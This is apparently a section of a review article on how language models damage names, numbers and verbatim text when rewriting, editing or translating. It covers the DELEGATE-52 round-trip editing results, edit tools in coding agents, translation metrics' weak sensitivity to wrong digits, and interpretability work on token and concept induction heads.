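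As a rough stand-in for names and technical terms, the researchers also counted capitalised words of three or more characters. They skipped the first word of a sentence unless it began with two capitals, as "DNA" does. Mean retention ranged from 0.704 for GPT-5.6 Terra, released in June 2026, to 0.870 for Qwen2.5, from 2024, so newer models did not do better. The rule exaggerates the losses a little because a name such as "Polycomb" is recorded as missing if a rewrite moves it to the start of a sentence.

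Shortening can't explain most of this, since 64% of the rewrites were longer than their originals. But a missing number is not necessarily an error, because the prompt called for an abstract that a general reader could follow and didn't include an instruction to keep the figures. A human editor might have dropped some too. The count also doesn't distinguish numbers the model left out from those it rounded or miscopied, and it doesn't detect numbers that now describe the wrong thing.

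Two people compared 80 of the rewrites with the originals and found changes that counting numerals would miss. One rewrite narrowed a finding about Eurasians to "Europeans and East Asians". Another dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase, and a third described a titration procedure that the original never mentioned. Nakajima and Mizuno use the sample to show which kinds of change occur, not to estimate how often.

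### Ten round trips with one document

Researchers normally need a correct version to judge a complicated edit against, and experts have to write one for each task. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoided this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* by using only edits that can be undone. Their test, DELEGATE-52, came out in April 2026 and covers 52 kinds of professional document, including recipes, subtitles, music notation, crystallography files and Python code.

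One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first splits the ledger into separate files by expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges those files back into one ledger in date order. If the model does both steps perfectly, the result matches the original ledger. A program that compares the two ledgers will find a payment of $412.50 that has changed to $421.50 or gone missing, but the comparison doesn't show which step caused the error.

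The model turns the original document *s* into an edited version *t*, then turns *t* into a reconstruction *ŝ*. The *reconstruction score* is sim(*s*, *ŝ*), which is 1 (or 100%) when nothing of substance has changed. The next round trip starts from *ŝ* with a different edit, so an early error stays in the document unless the model happens to reverse it. Ten round trips make twenty interactions.

The function sim is a separate program for each kind of document. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients doesn't lower it at all. The score therefore measures how well the meaning is preserved, not the exact wording. That works for a cook, but a user who needs a text back character for character could get a worse result than the score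 suggests.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. Each model received a document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the task did not need. The table gives the average scores of five of the models after two, ten and twenty interactions. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | 2 | 10 | 20 | Runs with a large loss |
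|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 looked equally good after one round trip but finished 16 points apart, so a short test would have missed the difference.

A run typically goes through several round trips almost untouched and then loses 10 to 30 points in one. Large losses account for about 80% of all the damage, so the slow, even decay in the averages doesn't describe single documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 80.9 combines a majority of runs without a large loss and a minority with serious damage. A user who finds nothing wrong in the first few edits has therefore learned little about the next one.

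Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the damage from the best models was mostly errors in content that remained. An accountant may notice that a ledger has become shorter, but a wrong amount in a complete ledger is harder to see.

Python was the only one of the 52 domains where most models still scored at least 98 after twenty interactions, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work. In Python, 17 of the 19 models reached that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached it in 11 domains. Models did worse on recipes and fiction. Laban and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models do best where a program can check the answer during training, as it can with code. Repetitive documents also came out better, although models struggle to copy long strings of nearly identical symbols.

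### Tools, size and the reply

In the main test the models had no tools, so they had to write out every document again in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models basic tools to read files, write files and run code. All four scored lower with the tools than without them, by about six points on average after twenty interactions. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

The models mostly didn't use the tools to make small, exact changes, which could have helped. GPT 4.1 relied on code alone in 10% of its tasks and GPT 5.4 in 45%. In the rest, they generated the text of at least some files themselves, as they had without tools. With tools, they also read two to five times as much text, which can itself lower accuracy. The tool set had no command for replacing one passage in a file, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would do with one.

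When the researchers varied only document length, GPT 5.4's score after twenty interactions fell from 91.4 with 1,000-token documents to 59.9 with 10,000-token documents. Removing the irrelevant material raised its score from 71.5 to 77.8.

The paper attracted enough attention that its three authors published a clarification in May. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) calls the test a deliberate stress test that doesn't measure whether users get their work done. It adds that commercial systems can include checks, specialised tools and human review, and that the basic tool set shouldn't be taken as representative of them. These are fair points about what the test covers, but the post gives no measurements of how much such additions help, and Microsoft sells products of this kind.

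Newer models have probably improved on these scores, since OpenAI's rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. But long tasks seem to have remained difficult for at least the next model, GPT-5.5. In *DocOps* (July 2026), it passed 72.5% of the easiest document tasks, which are mostly local edits, and 23.7% of the hardest, which are whole workflows. DocOps counts tasks passed, so its figures can't be compared with reconstruction scores.

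DELEGATE-52 leaves out the most ordinary kind of rewriting, such as "improve the style of this letter", because many different letters could have led to the same polished one and no instruction can undo the edit. It also measures only whether the content survived an edit, not whether the edit was good. A model that carries out half of an instruction has less to undo and may score higher as a result. An automatic check found that models had only partly followed the instruction in about one step in six.

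*EditPropBench* (2026) tests how models edit scientific manuscripts when one fact has to change. Its annotations sort the sentences into those that state the fact, those whose meaning depends on it, and those unrelated to it. If the number of patients goes from 120 to 150, for example, a percentage calculated from 120 must change as well. The benchmark's *collateral damage rate* is the share of unrelated sentences that the revision damages. A model can reach a rate of zero by changing too little, so the rate is only informative alongside the share of dependent sentences that the model updated correctly.

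### A hundred numbers, but not three hundred

Models did well on Python files in DELEGATE-52, but those files contained code that a model could make sense of. In the January 2026 test by Haque and colleagues, described in the first section, models had to copy long lists of meaningless numbers into Python. Five of the eleven models copied at least some lists of 100 numbers perfectly, but none perfectly copied a list of 300 or 500.

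On average across all models, 63% of the numbers were copied intact from lists of 100, 16% from lists of 300 and 7% from lists of 500. The models failed in two ways. In some runs the model copied a long stretch of the list and stopped. In others it wrote what looked like the right program but included none of the numbers. This happened in 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 57% of those with 500.

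The first kind may have little to do with copying. The best run of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b contained 269 numbers when the list had 300, and 271 when it had 500. The smaller gpt-oss-20b reached 265 and 259. Copying errors would not explain why each model's best runs ended at nearly the same point for both list lengths. The limit on output length that Haque and colleagues suspected would produce this pattern, and it would prevent even a model that never gets a digit wrong from copying all 300 numbers.

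A limit doesn't explain the programs with no correct numbers, or why Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, copied the lists of 100 perfectly in 67% of its runs when Llama 3.2, with 3 billion, did so in 95%.

The check looked for each number anywhere in the output, so it would have passed a program that declared all the numbers but left one out of the sum. It would also have rejected a number written in scientific notation, even if the value was right.

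### Short and long texts

Long texts require much more copying than short ones, but that alone does not show that models rewrite short texts safely and ruin long ones. Among abstracts that contain numerals, the median is two numerals, perhaps ten tokens in all. In a DELEGATE-52 run without tools, the model writes out a document of several thousand tokens twenty times. At 99.99% accuracy per token, the first section's formula for independent errors gives a 4,000-token document a 67% chance of coming out perfect, and twenty in a row a chance of about one in 3,000.

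The published scores don't fit that conclusion, though. Abstracts that contained numbers lost an average of 14% to 37% of them in a single rewrite, depending on the model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3% of a much longer document in its first round trip. But the abstract prompt left the model free to drop numbers, whereas splitting and merging a ledger only makes sense if every entry is kept. A low score on the abstracts may therefore mostly reflect omissions the prompt allowed, while a low score on a ledger means content is missing or wrong.

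Comparisons within one test are safer because only the document length changes. GPT 5.4 dropped from 91.4 to 59.9 as documents grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, which is the best evidence here that length itself does harm.

### Replacing a passage without retyping the file

Programmers often want to change one line in a file of a thousand. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found that several independent projects had arrived at the same method. The model sends the old passage and the new one, and an ordinary program looks for the old passage in the file and replaces it with the new one.

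*ChainSWE* (2026) includes typical instructions for such a tool. The old passage must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation, and occur only once. If it occurs more than once, the model must include more of the surrounding text.

If the pump maker from the first section corrects its temperature, the model could send "can jam above 185 °F" as the old passage and "can jam above 180 °F" as the new one. The model number, the quotation and the regulation stay the same because the model doesn't retype them. If the model miscopies the old passage as "can jam over 185 °F", the program finds no match and reports an error, so the mistake doesn't go unnoticed. The program doesn't catch mistakes in the new passage, which go straight into the file.

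*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) identifies the two common ways the match fails. The file doesn't contain the old passage, usually because of a small formatting difference, or it contains the passage several times, as with identical "if" statements. Agents often recover from the first failure. In one run described in *RealClawBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 got the message that its old text was not in the file, reread the file, corrected the edit and completed the task.

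Failed matches therefore slow the work more than they reduce its accuracy. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) describes a tool that edits named parts of a program, such as functions, instead of matching strings. When GPT-5-mini had to use exact string replacement instead of this tool, its cost rose by 38.7% and its accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points.

An edit can also fail when the model copies the text correctly. The programmer Armin Ronacher continued a recorded session in which about 20% of the edit calls by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 failed. The model had produced the right edit and then added nonsense at the end of the call, so the tool rejected it. A strict mode, which forces calls into the required form, removed the problem. According to Willison (2026), Ronacher suspects that training on Claude Code's edit tool made Anthropic's newer models worse at other tools. An overall failure rate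 for edits counts these cases together with miscopied text.

Some agents accept an old passage that is only nearly right. The agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine ways of matching in turn, starting with an exact match. Later ones ignore indentation, or look for a block with the same first and last lines and a roughly similar middle. This saves retries, but a loose match can change the wrong block, which is again a silent error. Developers disagree about whether saving retries is worth that risk. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares eleven coding agents, reports that Mistral's agent switched from approximate to exact matching between April and July.

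Instructions can also prevent some of these failures. *AT-AT* (2026), a system that improves tools by analyzing agents' logs, rewrote the description of one edit tool to instruct the model to re-read the file after a failed match and "copy the exact bytes".

Another option is to identify the place by line number. A *unified diff*, the standard format for code changes, gives each changed block's line numbers, length and text. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) compared formats using edits already known to be correct, which ruled out model mistakes. Search and replace still failed 11 times, always because the old passage occurred more than once. Diffs never failed, but they took 17% to 64% more tokens than the researchers' own format. Search and replace matched that format's token use on two of three collections.

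Unlike the program in that comparison, models have to work out the line numbers themselves. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) argues that search and replace has an advantage because its edits don't depend on these numbers, which are right only if the model has counted the whole file correctly.

Hash-tagged lines avoid both the counting and the retyping. When the model reads a file, each line carries a tag such as "4#WB", made of a line number and a short code. To replace a line, the model copies those four characters instead of the whole line. In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin cites an earlier test in which this method did better than matching the old text, and builds new tasks in several programming languages to check the result. The tasks start from working code and introduce small faults, such as a deleted statement or two swapped arguments, so they test short repairs more than long rewrites.

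None of these formats limits where the model may edit. An agent asked to change only a paper's title can also alter the abstract with a valid edit. *RevGuard* (2026) turns the user's request into a contract that states which parts the agent may change. The agent can't widen the contract while it has edits pending.

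## Studies of the measures: can a score see a changed name or digit?

General similarity scores often miss damaged names and numbers, so counting the damage requires a measure that reacts to it. In Laban and colleagues' DELEGATE-52 test, generic similarity explained at most 25% of the variance in scores from purpose-built comparison programs.

### One wrong digit in an account number

Suppose that the correct English translation of a landlord's letter reads:

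> Please pay the deposit of 900 euros into account DE89370400440532013000 by Friday.

The account number is a German IBAN of 22 characters. One system's only error in translating the letter is an 8 in place of the 3 before the final zeros. Another system gets the number right but writes "to account" instead of "into account", which is harmless. The table compares both versions with the correct translation.

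| Measure | Wrong digit | "to" for "into" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, account number only | fails | passes |
| Edit distance, account number only | 1 | 0 |
| Edit distance, whole sentence | 1 | 2 |
| BLEU, a word-overlap score | 76 | 76 |
| BERTScore, a meaning-similarity score (illustrative) | 0.996 | 0.996 |

BLEU counts how many of a translation's runs of one, two, three and four words also occur in a *reference*, a translation known to be good. With the full stop counted as a word, the version with the wrong digit shares 12 of 13 single words, 10 of 12 pairs, 8 of 11 triples and 6 of 10 runs of four with the reference. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.76, or 76 on the usual scale of 100. The harmless version has the same number of matches at each length, so it gets the same score.

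BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. If 24 tokens in a 25-token sentence match perfectly and the changed one has an assumed similarity of 0.9, the average is 0.996. Even a similarity of 0.5 would leave the average at 0.98.

Only the checks confined to the account number would alert a reader to the wrong digit. Edit distance over the whole sentence even ranks it as the smaller change. Within the number, an edit distance of one also suggests a copying slip, but converting that distance to a percentage gives 95% similarity, which looks like a good result.

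Unlike names and doses, an IBAN also contains its own check. The two digits after the country code are calculated from the rest, so a program can detect any single wrong digit without the source text.

### COMET picks the wrong year

COMET, the quality measure in the SemEval competition on names, is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It produces one score from the source, the translation and a reference. Its scores agree with human ratings better than BLEU's, partly because BLEU penalises an antonym as much as a synonym.

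Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for COMET's weak points by letting it choose translations. They trained models to translate between German and English and drew 100 random translations of each test sentence. COMET then compared every candidate with the others, treating each of the others in turn as the reference. If *x* is the source sentence and *C* the set of candidates, the winner is the candidate *h* with the highest value of

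(1/|*C*|) × Σ COMET(*x*, *h*, *h*′), summed over all *h*′ in *C*.

If COMET's score changes little when a number is wrong, translations with wrong numbers will be chosen too often. In one source text, a musician called Green left a band in 1970. The translation chosen with COMET gave the year as 1980, whereas the one chosen with chrF++, a measure that mostly counts shared runs of characters, had the right year.

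The researchers then compared the numbers in all the winning translations with those in the sources and checked by hand which mismatches were errors. When BLEU or chrF++ was used to choose the winners, about 4.5% of the numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version. The 2021 version was trained on more detailed human ratings, which are a better signal of overall quality, but this did not make it better at catching wrong numbers.

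Random candidates are worse than the translations a system would normally produce, which might distort a metric's scores, so Amrhein and Sennrich ran a more controlled test on the 2020 version. They took a human translation, damaged one item in it, and measured how far its average score against the same 100 candidates fell. The score fell by an average of 0.037 for a damaged number, 0.068 for a person's name and 0.232 for an ordinary noun. An unrelated sentence lowered it by between 1.3 and 1.6. Replacing one digit, as in the IBAN, lowered it by only 0.024 in translations into English and 0.011 in translations into German. The order stayed the same when they replaced the random candidates with two human translations.

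A score that reacts more strongly to errors in nouns than to errors in numbers and names is poorly suited to protected spans, because a reader can usually guess a misspelt noun but not a missing digit. BLEU and chrF++ reacted more strongly to errors in numbers and names.

Adding damaged translations to the training data helped only partly. The researchers retrained COMET with about 61,000 of them, roughly a tenth of the data, and subtracted a penalty from the human rating of each. With the largest penalty, COMET was more sensitive to several kinds of damaged number and name than to damaged nouns, but replacing a digit still lowered the score too little. Adding more damaged examples did not help further. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers almost identically, and that later training can't easily undo this.

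The weakness does the least harm when COMET grades a system's normal output, which contained fewer wrong numbers than the random candidates. It does more harm when developers use COMET to choose between outputs or train a model to raise its COMET score, since this may favor fluent sentences with wrong figures. The study covered one metric and one language pair.

### Test sets with planted errors

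Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, tested 14 metrics on 31,000 English translations from ten languages. For each item, they took a good machine translation and introduced one mistake, such as changing the year 1979 to 1997 or the television presenter Stephen Colbert to John Oliver. A metric passes an item if it scores the undamaged translation higher.

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, used 36,476 items in 146 language pairs. Like DEMETR, it pairs a better translation with a worse one, but the two may differ in wording as well as in the planted error. For names and numbers there are three levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the wrong version is the good translation with one change. At the hardest, the good version is a free translation, and the wrong one is the reference itself with one change:

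- **Reference:** "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album."
- **Good:** "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though."
- **Wrong:** "Michael Jackson, Prince and Garza were, however, influences on the album."

The wrong version differs from the reference by only one word. As the difficulty rose, performance fell much more steeply for metrics that use a reference than for metrics that compare the translation only with the source.

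The table gives the percentage of items each metric got right. ACES reports results on a scale from −1 to 1, converted here to percentages. Its column covers wrong numbers, names, dates and units, along with invented words and other content not in the source.

| Metric | DEMETR, wrong name | DEMETR, wrong number | ACES, wrong or invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 90.5 | 89.0 | 29 |
| chrF | 98.7 | 96.5 | 43 |
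| BERTScore | 99.1 | 98.9 | 47 |
| BLEURT | 100.0 | 98.7 | 57 |
| COMET (2020) | – | – | 51 |
| COMET (2021) | 98.8 | 80.4 | – |
| COMET (2022) | – | – | 73 |
| MetricX (best version, 2022) | – | – | 86 |

BERTScore is almost perfect on DEMETR, where the two translations are identical except for the error, and no better than chance on ACES. Comparing two translation systems is closer to the ACES test, because the systems will word the sentence differently, and the translation worded more like the reference can score higher despite a wrong name.

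Getting the order right also doesn't mean that the penalty is large enough to notice. Karpinska and colleagues measured the size of the penalty as a fraction of the worst case, in which the system returns an empty string:

penalty = (score of good translation − score of damaged one) / (score of good translation − score of empty string)

A wrong number lowered BERTScore by 0.044 on average. Putting the whole sentence in lower case lowered it by 0.33, more than seven times as much. Someone who receives one translation and its score has no correct version to compare it with, so they can't tell whether a wrong number or a matter of style lowered the score.

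Metrics that don't use a reference varied most. In DEMETR, COMET-QE, the version of COMET that uses only the source and the translation, scored the correct translation above one with a wrong number 53.2% of the time, which is close to guessing. PRISM-QE, which uses a translation model to score how well the translation fits the source, did so 99.5% of the time, so the missing reference doesn't explain COMET-QE's failure.

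ACES includes items that test units. In one, a German sentence describes a stretch of levee as "100 Fuß" long, the reference translation has "100 feet", and the good translation converts this to 30.5 metres. One wrong translation has "100 metres", which keeps the reference's number but makes the stretch more than three times as long. Amrhein and colleagues expected such items to be too hard for the metrics of the time and included them to encourage work on the problem.

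Song titles that should stay in English were much easier. The wrong version translates the title, for example turning "The Toxic Waltz" into "Der Toxische Walzer". chrF got 98% of these right because the reference contains the English title. COMET-QE, which doesn't use a reference, got 56%. The overall ACES score gives these errors a fifth of the weight of an ordinary mistranslation, on the assumption that an editor will easily spot them. That's a poor assumption for a translated web address, though it may hold for a song title.

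ACES also tests modal verbs, for example by changing "might" to "will". It leaves out "may" in the sense of permission, so a metric that does well on this test could still miss a change from "shall" to "may" in a contract.

Later metrics have improved, but not evenly. COMET rose from 51% to 73% between its 2020 and 2022 versions, but when Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) ran ACES again on the next year's metrics, they found no clear winner. Some metrics had become worse since 2022, and even those that improved overall got worse in some categories. One new metric, XCOMET, marks the errors in a translation as well as scoring it, which is more useful to an editor than a score alone.

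Planted errors show which mistakes a metric can detect, but not how often translation systems make them, so a metric that misses swapped names may still rank real systems sensibly if those systems rarely swap names. Both test sets also use single sentences, where one wrong digit has more weight than in a ten-page report.

### Adding names to the score

A rewritten text has no reference translation, so researchers compare it with the original. *Studying the role of named entities for content preservation* (Babakov, Dale and colleagues, 2022) tested how well similarity measures do this on texts full of names and times. A fine-tuned model rewrote messages about booking flights, restaurants and buses in an informal style. Crowd workers then rated 10,287 pairs as the same, similar with significant differences, or completely different.

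The researchers examined 400 pairs that the workers had judged to differ in meaning. In the vast majority, the rewrite had lost or damaged a name, a time or a similar detail. A request for a bus from Fresno to Sacramento lost Fresno, and "one thousand two hundred and forty dollars" became "one thousand and forty bucks". Damaged names were also common in the pairs on which the automatic measures disagreed most with the workers, and the measures mostly scored those pairs too high.

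They then mixed a name score into each measure:

new score = old score × (1 − *p*) + name score × *p*

Here *p* is the share of the two texts' words that belong to names, dates and the like. The name score is the number of these items that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. For the bus request, the texts share Sacramento and the date but not Fresno, so the name score is 2/3. Names and dates make up 11 of the 26 words, so *p* is 0.42. An old score of 0.90 would fall to 0.80. If a text contains no names, the score doesn't change.

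The table shows how closely some of the measures followed the workers' ratings, as a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Measure | Alone | With names |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore (best version) | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Averaged word vectors (word2vec) | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| METEOR | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The simple measures improved, but the strongest did not. Babakov and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models have already learned what names are. That fits poorly with their finding that damaged names account for many of the strongest measures' failures. The problem is more likely the name score, which had a correlation of only 0.06 on its own. It counts "3 restaurants" and "three restaurants" as different, and also "LAX" and "Los Angeles", so it lowers the score of many rewrites that the workers accepted.

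### Language models as judges

A language model can compare both texts and explain what changed, which a similarity score can't do. GEMBA-MQM, another 2023 metric, prompts GPT-4 with three worked examples to mark the errors in a translation. Researchers now use such judges widely, including in the summarisation studies of 2025 and 2026.

Those studies show how much the judge's design affects the result. Min and Chen's judge was too strict about some entries, yet could have missed a wrong character in an identifier. *From Tokens to Semantics* marks a summary as wrong if either of two verdicts does, which reduces missed errors but increases false alarms. If the two verdicts are independent and a judge misses 20% of errors, asking it twice cuts the misses to 4%. But if it raises a false alarm on 5% of correct summaries, asking twice raises that to almost 10%. If only 2% of the summaries contain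 an error, most of the alarms would then be false.

An evaluator can test a judge the same way as a metric, by planting errors. For example, the evaluator could change one character of a protected span in half of 300 correct outputs, then record the judge's misses and false alarms. If the judge finds all 150 errors, its true miss rate could still be about 2%. Some of the errors should be in long numbers with repeated zeros, because frontier models lose their place when they copy such strings and may do so when they compare them.

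There's little reason to use a judge to check an account number, since an ordinary program compares two strings without error. Judges are more useful where no program can list the acceptable answers, as with a translated quotation or a condition such as "above 185 °F".

### Exact match and correct changes

Exact match has the opposite fault. In Amrhein and Sennrich's study, it wrongly counted about 3% of all numbers as mismatches, for instance where a translator had written "15:00" for "3 pm" or "fifteen" for "15". As a result, the human reference from German into English scored 93.2 for agreement with the numbers in the source, lower than the 95.9 for the translation system's normal output.

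For people's names, a second human translation scored only 73.7 against the first, partly because the program that finds names makes mistakes. So if a system scored 75 on this test, we couldn't tell whether it was better or worse than a professional translator.

Inflected names, reformatted percentages and converted units fail in the same way. Even a program that converts units has to allow for rounding, because the ACES example gives 100 feet as 30.5 metres and the exact figure is 30.48. An evaluator who penalises all of these changes will favour systems that copy everything, including units the reader needs converted.

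### A recipe for evaluation

The way out is to decide before the test what counts as correct for each span. *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing* (2023), a study of informal rewriting, does part of this by specifying in advance the details that a rewrite must preserve, such as product names and street addresses. A full test also needs the forms that each detail may take. For a German translation of the pump notice from the first section, the list might include these:

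| Span | Kind | Permitted forms |
|---|---|---|
| HX-4410B | identifier | HX-4410B |
| `pumpctl lock --all` | code | `pumpctl lock --all` |
| Marta Lindgren | name | Marta Lindgren, Marta Lindgrens (genitive) |
| 3 April 2026 | date | 3. April 2026, 03.04.2026 |
| 185 °F | quantity | 85 °C, 85 Grad Celsius |
| relief valve | glossary term | Sicherheitsventil, with any case ending |
| "We don't trust that valve" | quotation | a person or tested judge decides |

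A program then searches the output for each permitted form. It must match whole strings, because a search for "HX-4410" also succeeds inside "HX-4410B". If it finds no permitted form, it looks for a near miss, such as a string within one or two edits. A near miss counts as altered, and anything else as omitted until a person has checked a sample, since a heavily reworded term looks like an omission to a program. Two rates follow:

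omission rate = omitted spans / all listed spans

alteration rate = altered spans / (correct spans + altered spans)

The summary in the first section kept three of the notice's eight spans. If the final "B" is removed from its model number, the omission rate is 5/8, or 63%, which is acceptable for a summary, but the alteration rate is 1/3, which is too high. A single score for spans found would be 25%, against 38% for the correct summary, so both summaries would look like failures. In a translation, the omission and alteration rates should both be close to zero.

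The program should also check every quotation, name and number in the output against the source. This catches invented details, which a list of source spans can't contain. Entity precision does this for names in summaries. Neither this check nor a search for the source spans in the output can detect two correct account numbers that have been swapped, so a person needs to read some of the outputs in full.

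The results should appear separately for each kind of span and for short and long spans. In a pooled score, a thousand correct dates can hide ten damaged IBANs, and a system that copies eight characters reliably may get credit for copying clauses of 300 tokens. Each figure should appear with the number of spans tested, because a system that copies 200 IBANs without an error could still have an error rate of 1.5%.

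## Studies inside the model: how copying works and why it turns into paraphrase

A score can show that a model changed an account number, but not how it happened. To learn how, researchers switch off parts of the network, replace a part's output on one text with its output on another, or build strings that should be hard to copy for a known reason.

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text and updates the lists in a series of layers. In each layer, several *attention heads* work in parallel to move information between tokens, a step called *attention*. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted average of what it reads from them to the token's list. Llama-2-7b, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total.

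### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy meanings

A *token induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and raises the probability of the token that followed it there. Suppose a model is copying the pump's number HX-4410B and has just written "441". An earlier layer has labelled every token in the notice with the token before it, so the "0" in the notice carries the label "441". The induction head attends to the token with that label and raises the probability of "0". The same steps then produce the "B", without using the number's meaning.

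*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second type, the *concept induction head*, which copies the meaning of a whole word. The researchers compare the two types with the two routes psychologists distinguish in reading, one from letters to sounds and one straight from the written word to its meaning. A patient who lost the first route after a brain injury read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school".

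To find the heads, they used words that the model reads as several tokens, such as "waxwing", which may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They wrote a line of random tokens ending in "waxwing", then a second line with the same random tokens followed by "w". A model that continues the pattern writes "ax". In a second version of the text, the first line held different random tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the first version, at the last random token before the final "w", and pasted it into the same place in the second. If "ax" became more probable, the head had carried information about the word's second token before the model reached its first. The score of a head is therefore

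concept score = average of [P(second token, with the pasted output) − P(second token, without it)]

where the average runs over 1,024 names. The token score works the same way, but with random tokens in place of the name, and it measures the effect on the very next token. As a check, the researchers also measured whether heads raised the probability of the second of several random tokens. Some did, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names, so the concept heads do not simply copy several arbitrary tokens at once.

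The two scores picked out mostly different heads. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", whose tokens are "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window", the next token to copy. Its concept heads attended to "ane", the last token, where earlier research had found that models tend to store a word's meaning. A few heads did some of both.

### A model that paraphrases when told to copy

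Feucht and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads of each type by replacing each head's output with its average over random documents. They gave the model a list of ten words and had it write a second list with their English translations, synonyms, antonyms or capitalised forms, or with the same words again. One version used random tokens instead of words.

Llama-2-7b got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms without its top concept heads, but it could still copy random tokens. When it lost its top token heads instead, it failed to copy random tokens but could still do the other tasks. It could still copy English words in both cases because each type of head could do this alone.

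An account number has no meaning that a concept head could carry, so copying it depends on token heads. Either kind of head can carry an ordinary word, but concept heads may change its form. This may be why Google Translate turned the web address "www.irgendwohin.com" into "www.somewhere.com" but mostly left phone numbers unchanged, although nobody has examined that system's heads.

In the most telling test, the researchers asked Llama-2-7b to copy a whole sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*, in which the narrator has reread "my comments to his lines" and caught himself borrowing light from "my poet's fiery orb". The intact model copied it perfectly. When the researchers disabled the top 32 token heads, about 3% of all its heads, the model wrote "my comments on his lines" and "his fiery orb", moved a phrase, and dropped the narrator's remark that he had reread them "not without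 pleasure". Llama-3-8b, a newer model, similarly rewrote code, changing a loop that picks every second item from a list into Python's more compact form for building lists.

Fluent rewording does not prove that a model overlooked the need to copy. In this case, the model was instructed to copy but could not do so exactly. A user who saw only the altered sentence would call this a recognition failure, because it reads as if the model had treated rewording as acceptable. But the error would persist even if the span were marked, which is the test suggested in the first section.

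Concept heads also help explain how a model translates. The researchers took the output of these heads from a prompt asking for the Italian translation of a Spanish word and pasted it into one asking for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. Pasting the output of another group of heads, which carry information about the task, changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

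In a follow-up on Llama-2-7b alone, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the heads as filters on the model's internal representation of a word. With the concept heads as the filter, subtracting "Greece" from "Athens" and adding "China" gave a result closest to "Beijing". This kind of arithmetic was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% without the filter. The token heads worked better for spelling and word forms, as in "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing". So the model represents both a word's meaning and its written form, and the two types of head read different parts of that representation.

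Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved much like Llama-2-7b in the list tests. The results for Pythia-6.9b, the model with the least training of the four, were less clear when its token heads were turned off. The contrast was also weaker for single-token words. The reworded sentences are individual examples. The researchers chose 32 heads because that number produced paraphrase without stopping copying altogether.

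Switching heads off shows that the model needs them for exact copying, but not that an intact model misquotes someone because these heads contribute too little. To show that, researchers would have to record the heads' activity while an intact model rewords a quotation it was supposed to copy.

### Strings that leading models could not copy

Outsiders can't switch off heads in commercial models, but they can give the models text to copy. Between 11 and 14 June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus on strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols, each containing only two distinct symbols. They built some strings by repeatedly joining two copies of the current string with a random symbol between them, so 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. The others were random draws in which 95% of the symbols were the letter *a* and 5% were *b*.

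A third test resembled office work. The models had to turn 200 to 500 readings from a simulated instrument, such as a pendulum or a pulse generator, into a Python list. The readings had two decimal places and repeated in an exact cycle of two to ten values.

All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. Output limits are unlikely to be the cause, at least for the self-repeating strings, because the longest needed 4,095 tokens and every model was allowed at least 8,192. The researchers turned off extra reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini, so these three might do better with more.

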